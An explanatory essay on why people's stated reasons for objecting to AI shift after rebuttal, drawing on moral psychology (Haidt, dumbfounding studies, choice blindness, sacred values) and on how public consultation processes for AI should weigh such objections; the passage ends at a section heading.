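# Public objections to AI whose stated reasons change, and how collective input processes should handle them

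## What is a shifting justification, and why does it matter when the public is asked about AI?

A shifting justification is a new reason that someone gives for the same objection after someone else answers their first one. This matters for AI because companies, public agencies and researchers now ask members of the public what AI systems should do, and often why. Some of them turn the answers into rules. If people's reasons can change while their objections stay the same, it is not obvious how much weight those reasons should carry.

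In March 2026, Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, described a case in which a colleague refuses to use AI and gives its water consumption as the reason. After reading a rebuttal, the colleague objects to AI's errors instead. When told that accuracy has improved a great deal, the colleague says that the value lies in struggling with the work oneself. Inzlicht concluded that people like this are rationalising, which means producing reasons for a verdict they reached on other grounds, here a gut feeling. This claim needs testing, since it goes further than the example can support and relies on a study by Inzlicht's own group, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, which concludes only that resistance to AI is "partly moral in nature".

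The colleague's three reasons are not equally strong. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues, in *why smart people make weak arguments*, an essay from a research group at Boston University, estimate that a text query uses about 10 to 25 millilitres of water, so one hamburger takes as much water as about 200,000 queries. They reject the claim that present consumption is vast, but take the worry about future growth in electricity demand more seriously. They only partly answer the objection about errors. They argue that invented facts were a worse problem in earlier models, but that the problem may never go away completely and matters where safety is at stake. Nobody answers the third reason in Inzlicht's story, and Kumar and colleagues accept it for some kinds of intellectual work.

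Inzlicht himself had defended much the same reason in print two weeks before he described the colleague. *Against frictionless AI* (Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht, 2026) argues that moderate difficulty helps people learn and makes their work meaningful to them, and that AI removes this useful difficulty along with the useless kind. In *Between Human and Machine*, a study of how university teachers describe their use of generative AI, most of the teachers described losing depth in exchange for efficiency, though nobody had asked them about such a trade-off. One said, "I got the result, but I lost the process." The teachers use AI, so their remarks cannot show what moves a person who refuses to, but they do show that people can start with this reason rather than turn to it after their other objections fail.

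The colleague may still be rationalising. Kumar and colleagues themselves think that many intellectuals and artists engage in motivated reasoning about AI because it threatens their income and status. But they add that pointing out the motive does not refute the arguments. Judging a claim by where it came from is the genetic fallacy. An objection is also not foolish just because no evidence would change the objector's mind. *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026) is a follow-up to the research from Inzlicht's group. By Inzlicht's account, Oldemburgo de Mello agrees that such a stance on AI could be reasonable and then asks whether it is.

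### Verdicts and reasons

A verdict is a judgement, such as "AI should not do this", apart from any reason for it. A stated reason is the reason a person gives for the verdict. An operative reason is a consideration that actually sustains the verdict, so that removing it would weaken or change the verdict. Answering a reason means showing that the claim it rests on is false, or fixing the problem it refers to. In these terms, Inzlicht claims that none of the colleague's stated reasons was operative.

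The definition of an operative reason has to allow for people who have more than one. If two reasons are each enough to support an objection, a person who loses one of them will still object, perhaps just as firmly, and will stop only after losing both. Philosophers call such an objection overdetermined. The person will seem immovable to anyone who answers one reason and then checks whether the objection remains, even though both reasons are operative.

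Surveys can ask separately about a person's verdict, stated reason and operative reason. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, showed 197 people short descriptions of possible AI systems, such as an AI lawyer or an AI nutrition planner. For each one, participants said whether anyone should develop it (the verdict), completed a sentence explaining why (the stated reason), and then completed another naming a condition under which they would switch sides. This last answer is something like the person's own guess at their operative reason. The guess may be wrong, because people can misjudge what would change their minds, and an unfinished sentence ending in "if" prompts them to name a condition even when they have none.

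### How the public's reasons reach an AI system

Value elicitation is any method of finding out what people value so that the result can guide a decision or an AI system. It can be as simple as asking someone which of two chatbot replies they prefer, or as involved as a weekend of discussion. A collective input process is an organised exercise in which many members of the public help to decide how AI should behave or be used. It often leads to changes in a constitution, a plain-language document of principles that developers use to train a model. In Collective Constitutional AI, for example, participants proposed principles and voted on them. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each prompt in a series and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared the results with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models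 should behave, and used the written explanations to draft changes or to check them.

Rankings are much easier to count than reasons, but reasons are worth collecting because they hold information that rankings leave out. A ranking, as *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) puts it, captures only the end result of a person's reasoning about values. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user tells a chatbot, in nonsense words, about "a flurk in my glooben". Two replies both politely ask what the user means, and a human rater prefers the second, longer one. An observer might infer a rule that replies should be detailed. But the rater explained that the first reply sounded snarky and dismissive, which supports a different rule about tone.

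An analyst also can't assume that a preference reflects a moral value. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) examined the comments people wrote about their choices between chatbot replies, in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the comments explicitly attributed the choice to values, and people often gave several reasons together.

Bell and colleagues therefore build their principles from the reasons people give. A language model rewrites each person's explanation as one or more general principles, and software groups similar principles, summarises each group and keeps the summaries that score best. This is better than guessing from the choice alone, but it does more harm when a stated reason did not drive the choice, because the rule is now built from that reason. OpenAI acknowledged a version of this problem. It did not take its final proposals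 back to the participants, so it may have misread what they meant.

### The counselling case

Suppose a regional health service wants to offer a chatbot to people in distress who call outside office hours, and it convenes a panel of residents to advise on the rules. One participant objects first on privacy grounds, because people will confess terrible things and the transcripts could leak. The organisers explain that the system runs on the service's own computers and deletes each conversation when it ends. She then says that a chatbot will give bad advice. The organisers present a trial in which independent clinicians judged the chatbot's advice to be as good as trained counsellors' advice. After some thought, she says that a person in distress deserves a human being. Throughout, she maintains that chatbots should not counsel people in distress.

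Any of the following may lie behind the change:

- Rationalisation: she disliked the idea from the start and found each reason afterwards to defend the dislike.
- Several independent reasons: she held all three before she arrived, and each is enough for her.
- A sacred value that is hard to put into words: human presence was what mattered, and privacy was easier to say to a room of officials.
- Distrust of the answer: she does not believe that the service will delete the conversations, and she changes the subject to avoid accusing anyone.
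- Learning during the talk: the third reason occurred to her only because the discussion cleared away the other two.

A transcript of the session would read the same under all five, and telling them apart takes tests that an ordinary discussion does not include. More than one can also apply at once. The last deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the word "shifting" makes any change sound like evasion. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), drawing on older research about consumer choice, treats preferences in new situations as usually formed through reflection rather than already held. Few people have a settled opinion about counselling by machine, so a participant who leaves with a better reason than she came with may have done what the organisers hoped.

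Her third reason is also more closely tied to the facts than it sounds. Zohar and colleagues cite a study in which people rated AI-written empathic replies above human ones and felt more heard, but the ratings dropped when they learned that an AI had written the replies. If that holds for people in distress, part of the benefit of being comforted depends on who does the comforting. A trial in which clinicians grade the quality of the advice would not measure that loss. So the organisers may have answered the second reason as she worded it but missed much of what she meant.

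### Two ways to get it wrong

If organizers take stated reasons at face value, they can discard a real objection because the first reason given for it was wrong. For example, a participant might object to an AI system on privacy grounds, and the organizers might drop the objection when the privacy claim turns out to be mistaken, even if the participant still objects.

Even careful designs carry this danger. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a publicly written constitution for a national AI model should record lasting disagreement by marking a provision "contested" and printing the minority's wording beside the majority's. The disagreement must survive informed deliberation, belong to a constituency and not just to individuals, and concern norms rather than facts that evidence could settle. The person who proposes the mark has to show that it meets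 all three conditions. These conditions sensibly keep the document from filling up with misunderstandings. But suppose the counselling participant, speaking for many residents who feel as she does, asks for the mark on grounds of privacy. Whether transcripts leak is a factual matter, so her request fails, although a disagreement about norms may well lie underneath. Any participant may propose the mark, so she can try again with her third reason if she has found it by then, but the burden of proof is hardest to meet for people who have the most trouble saying what is wrong.

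The opposite mistake is to fix a problem that was never the real reason for the objection. Here the health service pays for better encryption, records that it has dealt with the residents' concern, and launches the chatbot even though the objection is as strong as it was on the first evening. The encryption may still be worth having, but the health service is wrong to count it as an answer to her.

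Something close to this happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which in 2016 began using a statistical tool to score families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone reports them to a hotline. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) examines the official documents of that project and two others. At the county's community meetings, one topic was whether the tool would gather new data on families, and presenters explained that it used only data the county already held. The official record never shows the county considering, or even rejecting, a deeper objection, that the tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting. The outside stakeholders the county consulted were mostly professionals such as caseworkers, service providers and a judge, while the objection about poverty came from affected families in separate research. So, unlike in the counselling case, nobody's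 reasons shifted in front of the county's officials. But the case does show how an institution can answer a narrow question truthfully and still leave the main objection out of its consultation record.

If a process drops an objection as soon as its stated reason fails, it will lose some real objections. But if it treats each new reason as a new problem to fix, it may keep making fixes indefinitely, so guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely.

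### Objecting to how an AI behaves, and objecting to its use

Some objections are about what an AI system does, for example that it should not suggest changes in medication, or that it should pass a suicidal caller to a human. A rule can resolve these. Other objections are to using AI for that purpose at all, and improving the system's replies won't resolve them. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists the points in the making of an AI system at which the public could have a say. The first is whether to use AI at all, ahead of any choice about training data or objectives, and the paper notes that some people may consider any use of AI in a given setting harmful or unethical.

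Many exercises ask how an AI system should work without first asking whether it should be used. When OpenAI asked how its models should behave, a participant who thought that no chatbot should answer a person in distress still had to rank four replies, and could express that view only in the written comments. Definitions can also leave out the question of whether to use AI. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), a survey of participatory AI, counts a project only if it develops, deploys or maintains an AI system and has a documented way for affected people to influence decisions about it. That influence may extend to how the project defines the problem, but a consultation that ended with a decision to build nothing might not qualify. Pandey and Saxena argue that official records of participation tend to filter out certain kinds of input, including demands not to deploy a system.

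A personal refusal to use AI is also a separate case. Inzlicht's colleague declines to use it, but the story doesn't imply that the colleague wants to stop anyone else. Mun and colleagues asked participants separately whether an AI application should be developed and whether they would use it, scoring a yes as 1 and a no as −1. An AI telemarketer averaged 0.26 on development and −0.08 on use. An AI elementary school teacher averaged below zero on both, and one participant wrote that "a human touch is 100% necessary", which is an objection to AI doing that job.

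The counselling participant's verdict was of that kind from the first evening. But her first two reasons sounded like complaints about a faulty product, so the organisers responded by reporting on the product. When she gave her third reason, it seemed to them that she was changing the subject.

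## Do people know the reasons for their moral judgements?

People often do not know what led them to a judgement, though most can give an explanation that sounds convincing, including to themselves. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (Haidt, 2001) describes one of the experiments they relied on, in which participants took electric shocks. Some were first given a placebo and told it would cause palpitations and a fluttering stomach. This group took four times as much shock as the others, apparently because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. Only a quarter of them said they had made that connection. The rest gave other explanations, such as having got used to shocks while building radios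 as a teenager.

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain a choice by looking for a plausible theory of why someone would make it, and then for signs that the theory fits, rather than by remembering how they chose. The theory usually comes from their culture. It may be right, but it is still a guess, like one an observer might make. Opponents of AI have plenty of theories to pick from. Kumar and colleagues use the philosopher Dan Williams's phrase "a marketplace of rationalizations" for the newspapers, newsletters and social media threads that offer ready-made criticisms. A person who gives up one reason can easily find another there.

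### Intuition first, reasoning afterwards

Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist then at the University of Virginia, extended this doubt to morality with the social intuitionist model. Haidt uses "moral intuition" to mean a judgement that appears in the mind suddenly, with a feeling of good or bad and no awareness of having weighed evidence. Moral reasoning is slower and takes effort, and people know they are doing it. The model's central claim is that intuition usually produces the judgement and that reasoning comes afterwards, if at all.

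Suppose a man hears that his local health service plans to offer counselling by chatbot. He feels at once that this is wrong, and if nobody asks him why, he may think no further about it. If his sister asks, he looks for arguments that support the verdict he already has and gives them to her. Haidt thinks such arguments rarely persuade by their logic. When they work, they usually do so by giving the listener a new intuition, for instance by making her picture a frightened caller talking to a machine. She may also come to share his view without any argument, because she trusts him. When she answers, he goes through the same steps again.

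Haidt allows that private thought can also change a moral judgement, in two rarer ways. People sometimes reason their way to a conclusion that contradicts their intuition, mostly when the intuition is weak and they have mental capacity to spare. They may also imagine themselves in someone else's position and form a new intuition that competes with the old one. Both could matter for unfamiliar uses of AI, about which many people may have only weak intuitions.

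Usually, though, people make the judgement first and then look for arguments to defend it. We should then expect their stated reasons to change when someone rebuts them, because the judgement never depended on those reasons. Haidt compares expecting a rebuttal to change an opponent's mind to expecting a dog to become happy when you wag its tail by hand.

Haidt offered the model as a plausible alternative to existing theories, not as established fact, and much of the early evidence can be interpreted in more than one way. For example, Elliot Turiel and colleagues found in 1991 that people who thought life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, while people who thought it begins later generally did not. Turiel's group thought the belief about when life begins led to the judgement about abortion. Haidt replied that a gut feeling against abortion could equally well produce the belief.

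General research on biased reasoning is also limited evidence for the claim about moral judgement. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the field, notes that most demonstrations of motivated reasoning concern people's judgements about themselves, such as how clever or healthy they are, whereas people usually make moral judgements about matters in which they have no direct stake. The review accepts, however, that moral judgements can also bias later reasoning. Its caution about direct stakes applies more to a resident on an advisory panel than to an illustrator whose income AI threatens.

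Haidt warns that making people search for the reasons behind an attitude can temporarily change it, and that an interviewer who challenges every answer may draw out unnaturally reasoned judgements. An organiser who asks participants to explain their views may therefore alter the views they are trying to record.

### The dumbfounding interviews

The best-known evidence for the model comes from interviews designed to remove every reason a person could give. For *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) interviewed about 30 students at the University of Virginia, using five tasks described in *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015). The researchers expected students to reason calmly about the Heinz dilemma, a standard problem in which a man must decide whether to steal a drug to save his wife. They expected students to have trouble with the other four tasks: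 a story about incest, a story about cannibalism, an invitation to drink juice after an experimenter had dipped a sterilised cockroach in it, and an invitation to sign away one's soul after death.

In the incest story, two adult siblings, Julie and Mark, decide to have sex once while travelling. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret, feel closer afterwards and decide not to do it again. Most students said this was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects, the interviewer reminded them of the contraception. When they mentioned emotional damage, the interviewer replied that the story ruled it out. Students tried one argument after another, laughed nervously and fidgeted. Many finally said they knew it was wrong but could not explain why. Holding to a moral judgement while admitting that one can give no reason for it is called moral dumbfounding.

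Few students changed their minds. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) report in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that 20% of the students found the siblings' behaviour acceptable at the start and 32% at the end, a shift of about four people. The remaining 68% kept their verdict, but treating them all as having no reason overstates the effect, since a person can keep a verdict because they still believe one of their reasons. In an interview with the philosopher Tamler Sommers (2005), Haidt described some participants who ran out of reasons as flustered and others as "comfortably dumbfounded", meaning that they calmly said it was just wrong.

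This finding changed moral psychology, but the evidence for it was thin. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Just wrong?* that for almost two decades the only direct evidence was this one small study, which never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

### Had the participants run out of reasons?

Royzman and colleagues suspected that the interviewer's answers to the students' reasons had satisfied only the interviewer. Even when a story states that nobody suffered, readers interpret it using what they know about families. In their first study, 24 students rated how believable they found each part of the story, from 0 to 100. The claim that the siblings would keep the secret averaged 83, the claim that sex would not harm their relationship averaged about 25, and the claim that it would have no bad consequences for them or those close to them averaged 20.

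The researchers then repeated the interview with 28 other students, 21 of whom disapproved. An interviewer recited the story's safeguards to 19 of these and said that no harm had occurred or would occur. None of the 19 changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons they stated fell from about two each to fewer than one for every three students. Fifteen of the 21 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. On the original researchers' criteria, they looked dumbfounded. But when the interviewer asked what they believed, all 21 said they could not accept that the act would have no bad consequences.

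The interview changed what students were willing to say, but their beliefs about the story hardly changed. The interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of the students who had dropped reasons they still believed, and all 17 agreed that they should not have given those reasons up. Most said that they had felt under pressure or had thought the rules of the exercise required them to assume no harm. Some had abandoned reasons that the interviewer's argument did not address. Of the ten students who had objected that incest breaks a moral rule, seven said they had no reason soon after hearing that nobody would suffer, although a rule of that kind does not depend on harm.

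The counselling participant from the previous section could be in the same position. She stopped talking about privacy after the organisers told her that the service deletes each conversation. The organisers might reasonably have recorded her concern as settled, but she may only have decided that it would be rude to keep doubting them.

In their third study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count the people who really had no reason for their judgement. They surveyed 53 students several times over a semester and excluded anyone who doubted that the act was harmless or who thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong even when nobody suffers. That left 14 students, four of whom had disapproved. After further interviews, one of the four still disapproved and could not reconcile this with his other answers. The researchers therefore put the rate of dumbfounding at one in 53, which is not statistically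 distinguishable from zero. They also found that disbelief in the story's assurance about the relationship predicted disapproval, and that disgust no longer did once they controlled for this disbelief.

This evidence has the same weakness as the abortion example. People who already think the act is wrong may expect it to end badly for that reason. The students in the third study reported their beliefs about harm four weeks after giving their verdicts, so the study cannot establish which came first. Royzman and colleagues concede that some of these beliefs may follow from the verdict, but they answer that the students held them sincerely, and that a person who sincerely believes an act is harmful has a reason to disapprove of it. That is enough to show that these students were not dumbfounded, but it does not settle whether their beliefs about harm led to their verdicts.

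### How often dumbfounding survives a stricter test

Cillian McHugh, a psychologist at the University of Limerick, and several co-authors focused on this gap in their reply, *Reasons or Rationalisations*. They describe two bored friends. One suggests a swim, and the other says it is too much effort. The first then remembers that the beach will be crowded because of a surfing competition, and the second replies, "Yeah exactly!" He has endorsed a good reason for staying away, but it did not produce his decision. Students who tick a box about harm or norms may be doing the same.

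They therefore attributed a verdict to a principle only if participants both endorsed the principle and mentioned it when explaining the verdict in their own words. In two of their three studies, they also checked whether participants applied the idea of harm to other activities, such as boxing and contact sports. In the largest study, with 502 people online, 88 (about 18%) chose the answer that the siblings' behaviour was wrong but they could not think of a reason. After the strictest exclusions, 69 remained, or about 14% of the whole sample. The corresponding shares in the two smaller studies were 7% and 9%. Many more participants gave reasons than said they had none.

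McHugh and colleagues' best evidence against the earlier method came from people who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour. In the largest study, 66 of these 125 people had endorsed one of the two principles that were supposed to explain disapproval, so endorsing a principle is a poor guide to why other people disapproved. They also objected that four of Royzman's 53 students had looked dumbfounded until interviewers pointed out their inconsistencies, which is itself a form of social pressure.

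Their own test is probably too strict in one respect. In the second study, only one of 111 participants applied the harm principle consistently across all three extra questions. But someone can think that harm to a family counts against incest and still accept boxing because boxers consent to being hurt. The researchers acknowledge that people may hold narrower principles about particular kinds of harm. Participants may also still hold a reason that they leave out of a written answer. Together, the two groups have shown that endorsing a reason is weak evidence that it influenced someone's judgement, and that dropping a reason is weak evidence that the person no longer believes it.

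The measured rate of dumbfounding also depends on which answers researchers count. In two computer-based studies, *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) found rates of 20% and 16% when counting only people who admitted having no reason. The rates rose to 32% and 24% when the count included people who wrote things like "it's just wrong", which Royzman's group would read as a short statement of a moral rule. Circumstances may matter too. The main result of a later paper from McHugh's group is its title, *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023). A tired or distracted participant at an evening meeting may have better reasons than she manages to give.

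*Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* suggests that people can hold a firm moral judgement without being able to give reasons for it because they pick up taboos without discussing them. They learn that everyone calls incest wrong, perhaps from an expression of disgust and a change of subject, so they never practise explaining why. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a Scottish Parliament committee that took less than a minute in January 2016 to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults, and did not debate its arguments. People argue about AI constantly, by contrast, so most objectors will have reasons ready, whether or not those reasons are what led them to object.

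Astuti and Bloch, two anthropologists, offer another explanation for the students' silence, drawn from long fieldwork in Madagascar. People there describe incest with a word that means calamity, and they too struggle to explain why it is so terrible. Astuti and Bloch think that a question about two siblings makes them imagine a society where siblings may have sex and the rules of kinship no longer hold. They suggest that the American students had a similar thought, so arguments about Julie and Mark's contraception did not address their objection. They did not interview those students, so this remains a hypothesis, but the kind of misunderstanding it describes is familiar. For example, a resident may object to living in a society that leaves lonely people to machines, while the organisers keep telling her how reliable one chatbot is.

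### Defending an answer one did not give

In the dumbfounding interviews, people kept their verdicts even when they could no longer give reasons for them. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg, in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), showed that people can also give good reasons for a verdict that is not theirs. They gave 160 people a paper survey on a clipboard and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. One group rated general principles, and the other rated statements about current controversies, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism.

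When participants turned the first page over the clipboard, a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to a patch of glue on the clipboard's back. This exposed the same statements with their meaning reversed, so that "forbidden" might now read "permitted", but the participant's rating stayed the same. The researchers then asked participants to read several statements aloud and explain their answers, including two reversed statements. Participants failed to notice more than half of the reversals, a failure researchers call choice blindness, and 69% missed at least one of their two. About half argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original position at least once.

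A fluent and sincere explanation is therefore poor evidence that the reasons it gives led to the judgement. This matters for exercises such as OpenAI's, where participants ranked chatbot replies and then explained their rankings in writing. Some of the explanations may be accurate, but readers cannot tell which ones from how clear they are.

The experiment bears less directly on shifting justification. Hall and colleagues secretly reversed people's verdicts and found that many accepted the change, whereas someone whose reason shifts keeps her verdict while another person openly argues against it. She could hold a firm view without understanding well where it came from. Many of Hall's participants seem to have held their views loosely, at least on the statements whose reversal they missed. Nearly a third noticed both reversals.

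### What rationalisation and reasoning might be for

The psychologist Fiery Cushman argued in *Rationalization is rational* (2020) that making up reasons after the fact still serves a purpose. Instincts, habits and social norms guide much of what people do, and these can contain useful information that nobody has put into words. When a person acts on one of them and then invents beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, they turn some of that information into a form they can reason with. Cushman calls the result a useful fiction, because the person did not act on those beliefs and desires but adopting them can improve later decisions.

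If this applies to the counselling participant, her unease would have come from norms about how to treat people in distress, and her search for a reason would have gradually made those norms explicit. Her third reason would then be both a rationalisation and the best account of what is at stake. But the argument depends on the norm being a good one, because a prejudice is also a habit of response, and putting it into words does not make it wise. Cushman is also mainly concerned with how people explain their own actions, so applying the argument to judgements about other people's technology is a further step.

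The cognitive scientist Tom Stafford disputed the starting point of Cushman's article in a commentary, *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated* (2020). He argued that the experimental effects are small and reveal little about how common or lasting rationalisation is outside the laboratory. Some supposed examples are also consistent with participants knowingly responding to reasons. In Royzman's interviews, for example, students who appeared to have abandoned reason were following what they took to be the interviewer's rules.

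Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved for argument between people, to help them persuade others and judge the arguments others offer. If so, people should be one-sided and rather lazy when they defend their own views, because their listeners will point out the weaknesses, and more demanding when they are the listeners. Mercier tested this with Emmanuel Trouche, Johansson and Hall in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), using a version of the choice-blindness trick. Participants gave arguments for their answers to reasoning problems and later judged arguments that supposedly came from other people, one of which was their own. More than half of those who did not recognise their own argument rejected it, and they rejected it more often when it supported a wrong answer.

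Mercier and Sperber share Haidt's view that people mostly give reasons for an audience, but they expect more from the audience. Their theory also offers an innocent explanation for a weak first reason, which is that it is efficient in conversation to start with whatever comes to mind and look for something better only if the listener objects. Inzlicht's colleague may have mentioned water because it is usually enough to end the conversation. If the theory is right, the order in which people give reasons is weak evidence of which ones matter most to them.

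The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author of the essay by Kumar and colleagues, defends moral thought more strongly in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018), arguing that quick, unconscious judgements can themselves be reasoned. People's judgements respond to whether an act was intentional and how much harm it did, even when they cannot state the principle they are following, as speakers follow rules of grammar that they could not write down. If May is right, people who cannot explain a judgement show only that they cannot report the inference behind it.

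May also argues that anyone who wants to discredit moral beliefs by exposing their causes faces a dilemma. They must find an influence that is both powerful and irrelevant to whether the belief is true. But plainly irrelevant influences, such as a bad smell in the room, tend to have small effects, and many powerful ones, such as concern about harm, are relevant. A more pessimistic commentary on the book, *Rationalization, controversy, and the entanglement of moral-social cognition* (2019), argues that moral thinking is inseparable from social thinking, which tends to rationalise deep inequality. If so, an influence can be both powerful and bad, at least in an unjust society. The threat to income and status that Kumar and colleagues describe could plausibly be such an influence on objections to AI, though they add that the people under threat often know the most about the work.

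### What a new reason reveals about one person

A change of reason is, by itself, very weak evidence that someone is rationalising. It would be strong evidence only if people who rationalise switched reasons much more often than people who do not. Suppose an organiser thinks the counselling participant is equally likely to be rationalising or to have several sincere reasons. If nine out of ten people of either sort would offer a new reason once someone had answered the first, then hearing her new reason should not change the organiser's estimate. Nobody has measured these proportions for objections to AI, but there is no obvious ground for expecting them to differ much, since a person with several reasons will also turn to the next one.

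The dumbfounding rates do not measure how often people who change their reasons have none. They count only people who admitted to having no reason, and someone who offers a new reason has not admitted this. They also come mostly from one story, which its writers designed to rule out the usual objections. A rate of 14% for that story therefore does not mean that an objector to AI has a 14% chance of having no reason.

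It is safer to infer that her first stated reason may not have been the most important one, and that she may not know which was. The same applies to people who support the chatbot, because the research does not show that poor self-knowledge is limited to objectors. The organisers also should not assume that she has given up a reason because she has stopped repeating it. They can ask her whether she believes the service will delete the conversations. Royzman's interviewers found this kind of question far more revealing than asking people for their reasons again.

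If they do find that she felt the unease first and thought of every reason later, that would explain how she came to object, but it wouldn't settle whether a person in distress deserves a human being. Haidt was explicit that his model describes how people make moral judgements and does not settle how they ought to make them. Some verdicts are also stable because the person believes that nobody may trade away the thing at stake, which has little to do with poor self-knowledge.

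## What happens when an objection rests on a value its holder will not trade?

A sacred value, also called a protected value, is one whose holder says that nobody may trade it for money or other ordinary goods. An objection based on such a value tends to outlast the practical reasons people give for it, and an offer of compensation can strengthen it. If the counselling participant holds as a sacred value that society owes people in distress a human being to talk to, better encryption and a successful trial will not weaken her objection. But many people who say they would never give up a value make exceptions once they think of a hard enough case, or once the harm becomes small enough.

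### Rules about what people may do

*Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) argues that values people refuse to trade come from rules about actions. On this account, a person who protects old forests follows a rule against destroying them, and objects to taking part in the destruction as well as to its results. Moral philosophers call such rules deontological. Because the rule forbids the act whatever the benefit, the theory predicts that the holder will refuse every trade. The holder might say, for example, that no economic gain could justify clear-cutting an old-growth forest.

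The theory also predicts indifference to quantity. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) explains that people who treat forests as a protected value tend to say that destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. This judgement makes sense if the wrong lies in breaking the rule against destroying forests. Similarly, if a health service offered to run its chatbot only on weeknights, the compromise would not address the concern of someone who objected to the chatbot on these grounds.

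People who hold such a value also apply the rule to everyone. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, tested for this by asking whether the practice would be wrong "even in a country where everyone thought it was not wrong". Yet each person feels most responsible for their own conduct. People who protect forests say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would change nothing because somebody else would buy the shares instead. Inzlicht's colleague could hold a similar rule against using AI. If so, showing how little water one query takes would not answer the objection.

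The last two predictions concern how people react when someone proposes a trade anyway. The first is that they get angry. *What's bad is easy* (2007), a paper on taboo values, reports that when surveys asked people how much money they would accept in return for environmental damage, some filled the margins with long diatribes about the researchers' insensitivity. The second is that they engage in wishful thinking and deny that anyone needs to make the trade. Someone who refuses to trade away either forests or jobs may insist that a well-run country never has to choose between them.

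In the five studies of *Protected Values*, people who refused trade-offs also tended to show these other properties. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) found in *Moral opposition to genetically engineered food in the United States, France, and Germany* that people who said a practice should be banned whatever its risks and benefits also tended to be indifferent to quantity and to apply their objection to everyone. These correlations fit the idea that people are following a rule, but strong dislike might produce several of the same answers.

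Sacred values cause an arithmetic problem when public preferences are added up. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 residents what sum would make up for losing a forest, and one of them says that no sum would. Taken literally, her answer puts an infinite value on the forest, which makes the average infinite whatever the other 999 say. If another resident places infinite value on something that only cutting the forest could pay for, the survey gives no basis for choosing between them. Baron and Leshner note that survey designers often treat such refusals as a flaw in the method and try to avoid them, for instance by asking people to accept or reject a stated amount. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whom they quote, instead faults the method for having no place for irreplaceable goods.

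### Anger at people who consider the trade

The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls trading a sacred value for an ordinary one, such as money, a taboo trade-off. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) found that people responded to such trades with moral outrage. In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. They condemned an administrator who kept the money for the hospital. They also thought less of one who saved the boy after long deliberation than of one who saved him at once. When the administrator had to choose between two sick children, they thought better of him if he deliberated for a long time.

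People can be angry that someone considered a trade even if that person then refuses it. An organiser who opens a meeting by proposing to weigh human contact against cost may offend the participant, however fairly the two are weighed. Politicians run a similar risk. In research by Tetlock that the economist Bryan Caplan recounts in *Tetlock and Taboo*, students read arguments about abortion from politicians on both sides. The more fully a politician acknowledged the other side's case, the less the politician's own side trusted them, and the other side hardly liked them any better. Only deeply ambivalent students preferred the politician who saw both sides.

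*Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people who refuse to trade a sacred value often go along with the trade once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. A routine trade exchanges one ordinary good for another, and a tragic one sets two sacred values against each other. The health service could say that its chatbot will save two million pounds, or that it will free counsellors to sit with the most desperate callers, and both might be true of the same plan. If the participant accepts the second description, she may have learned that the money will go to people in distress, which matters to her, or the wording may have hidden the part she minds. The organisers could not tell which had happened from her agreement alone.

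Tetlock also tested almost directly whether people's practical reasons sustain a taboo. About 90% of the people he asked opposed legal markets in human organs and in babies for adoption. They mostly objected that the rich would get the organs and babies, that the poor would sell out of desperation, and that other solutions might exist. About 60% still objected when he asked them to suppose that the poor had vouchers to buy with, that everyone had a generous guaranteed income, and that every other method had failed.

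Caplan concludes that there is "just no pleasing most people", but about a third of the opposition disappeared. Those people apparently did object for practical reasons. The 60% who remained opposed probably include people who hold the matter sacred, and others who had a further practical worry or could not believe in a society with no desperate poor, much as Royzman's students could not believe in harmless incest. Caplan thinks that many taboos are silly, but he has one himself. He would not accept murdering innocent people for their organs to save more lives, and he tells readers that no argument will change his mind.

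### What money and symbolic concessions do

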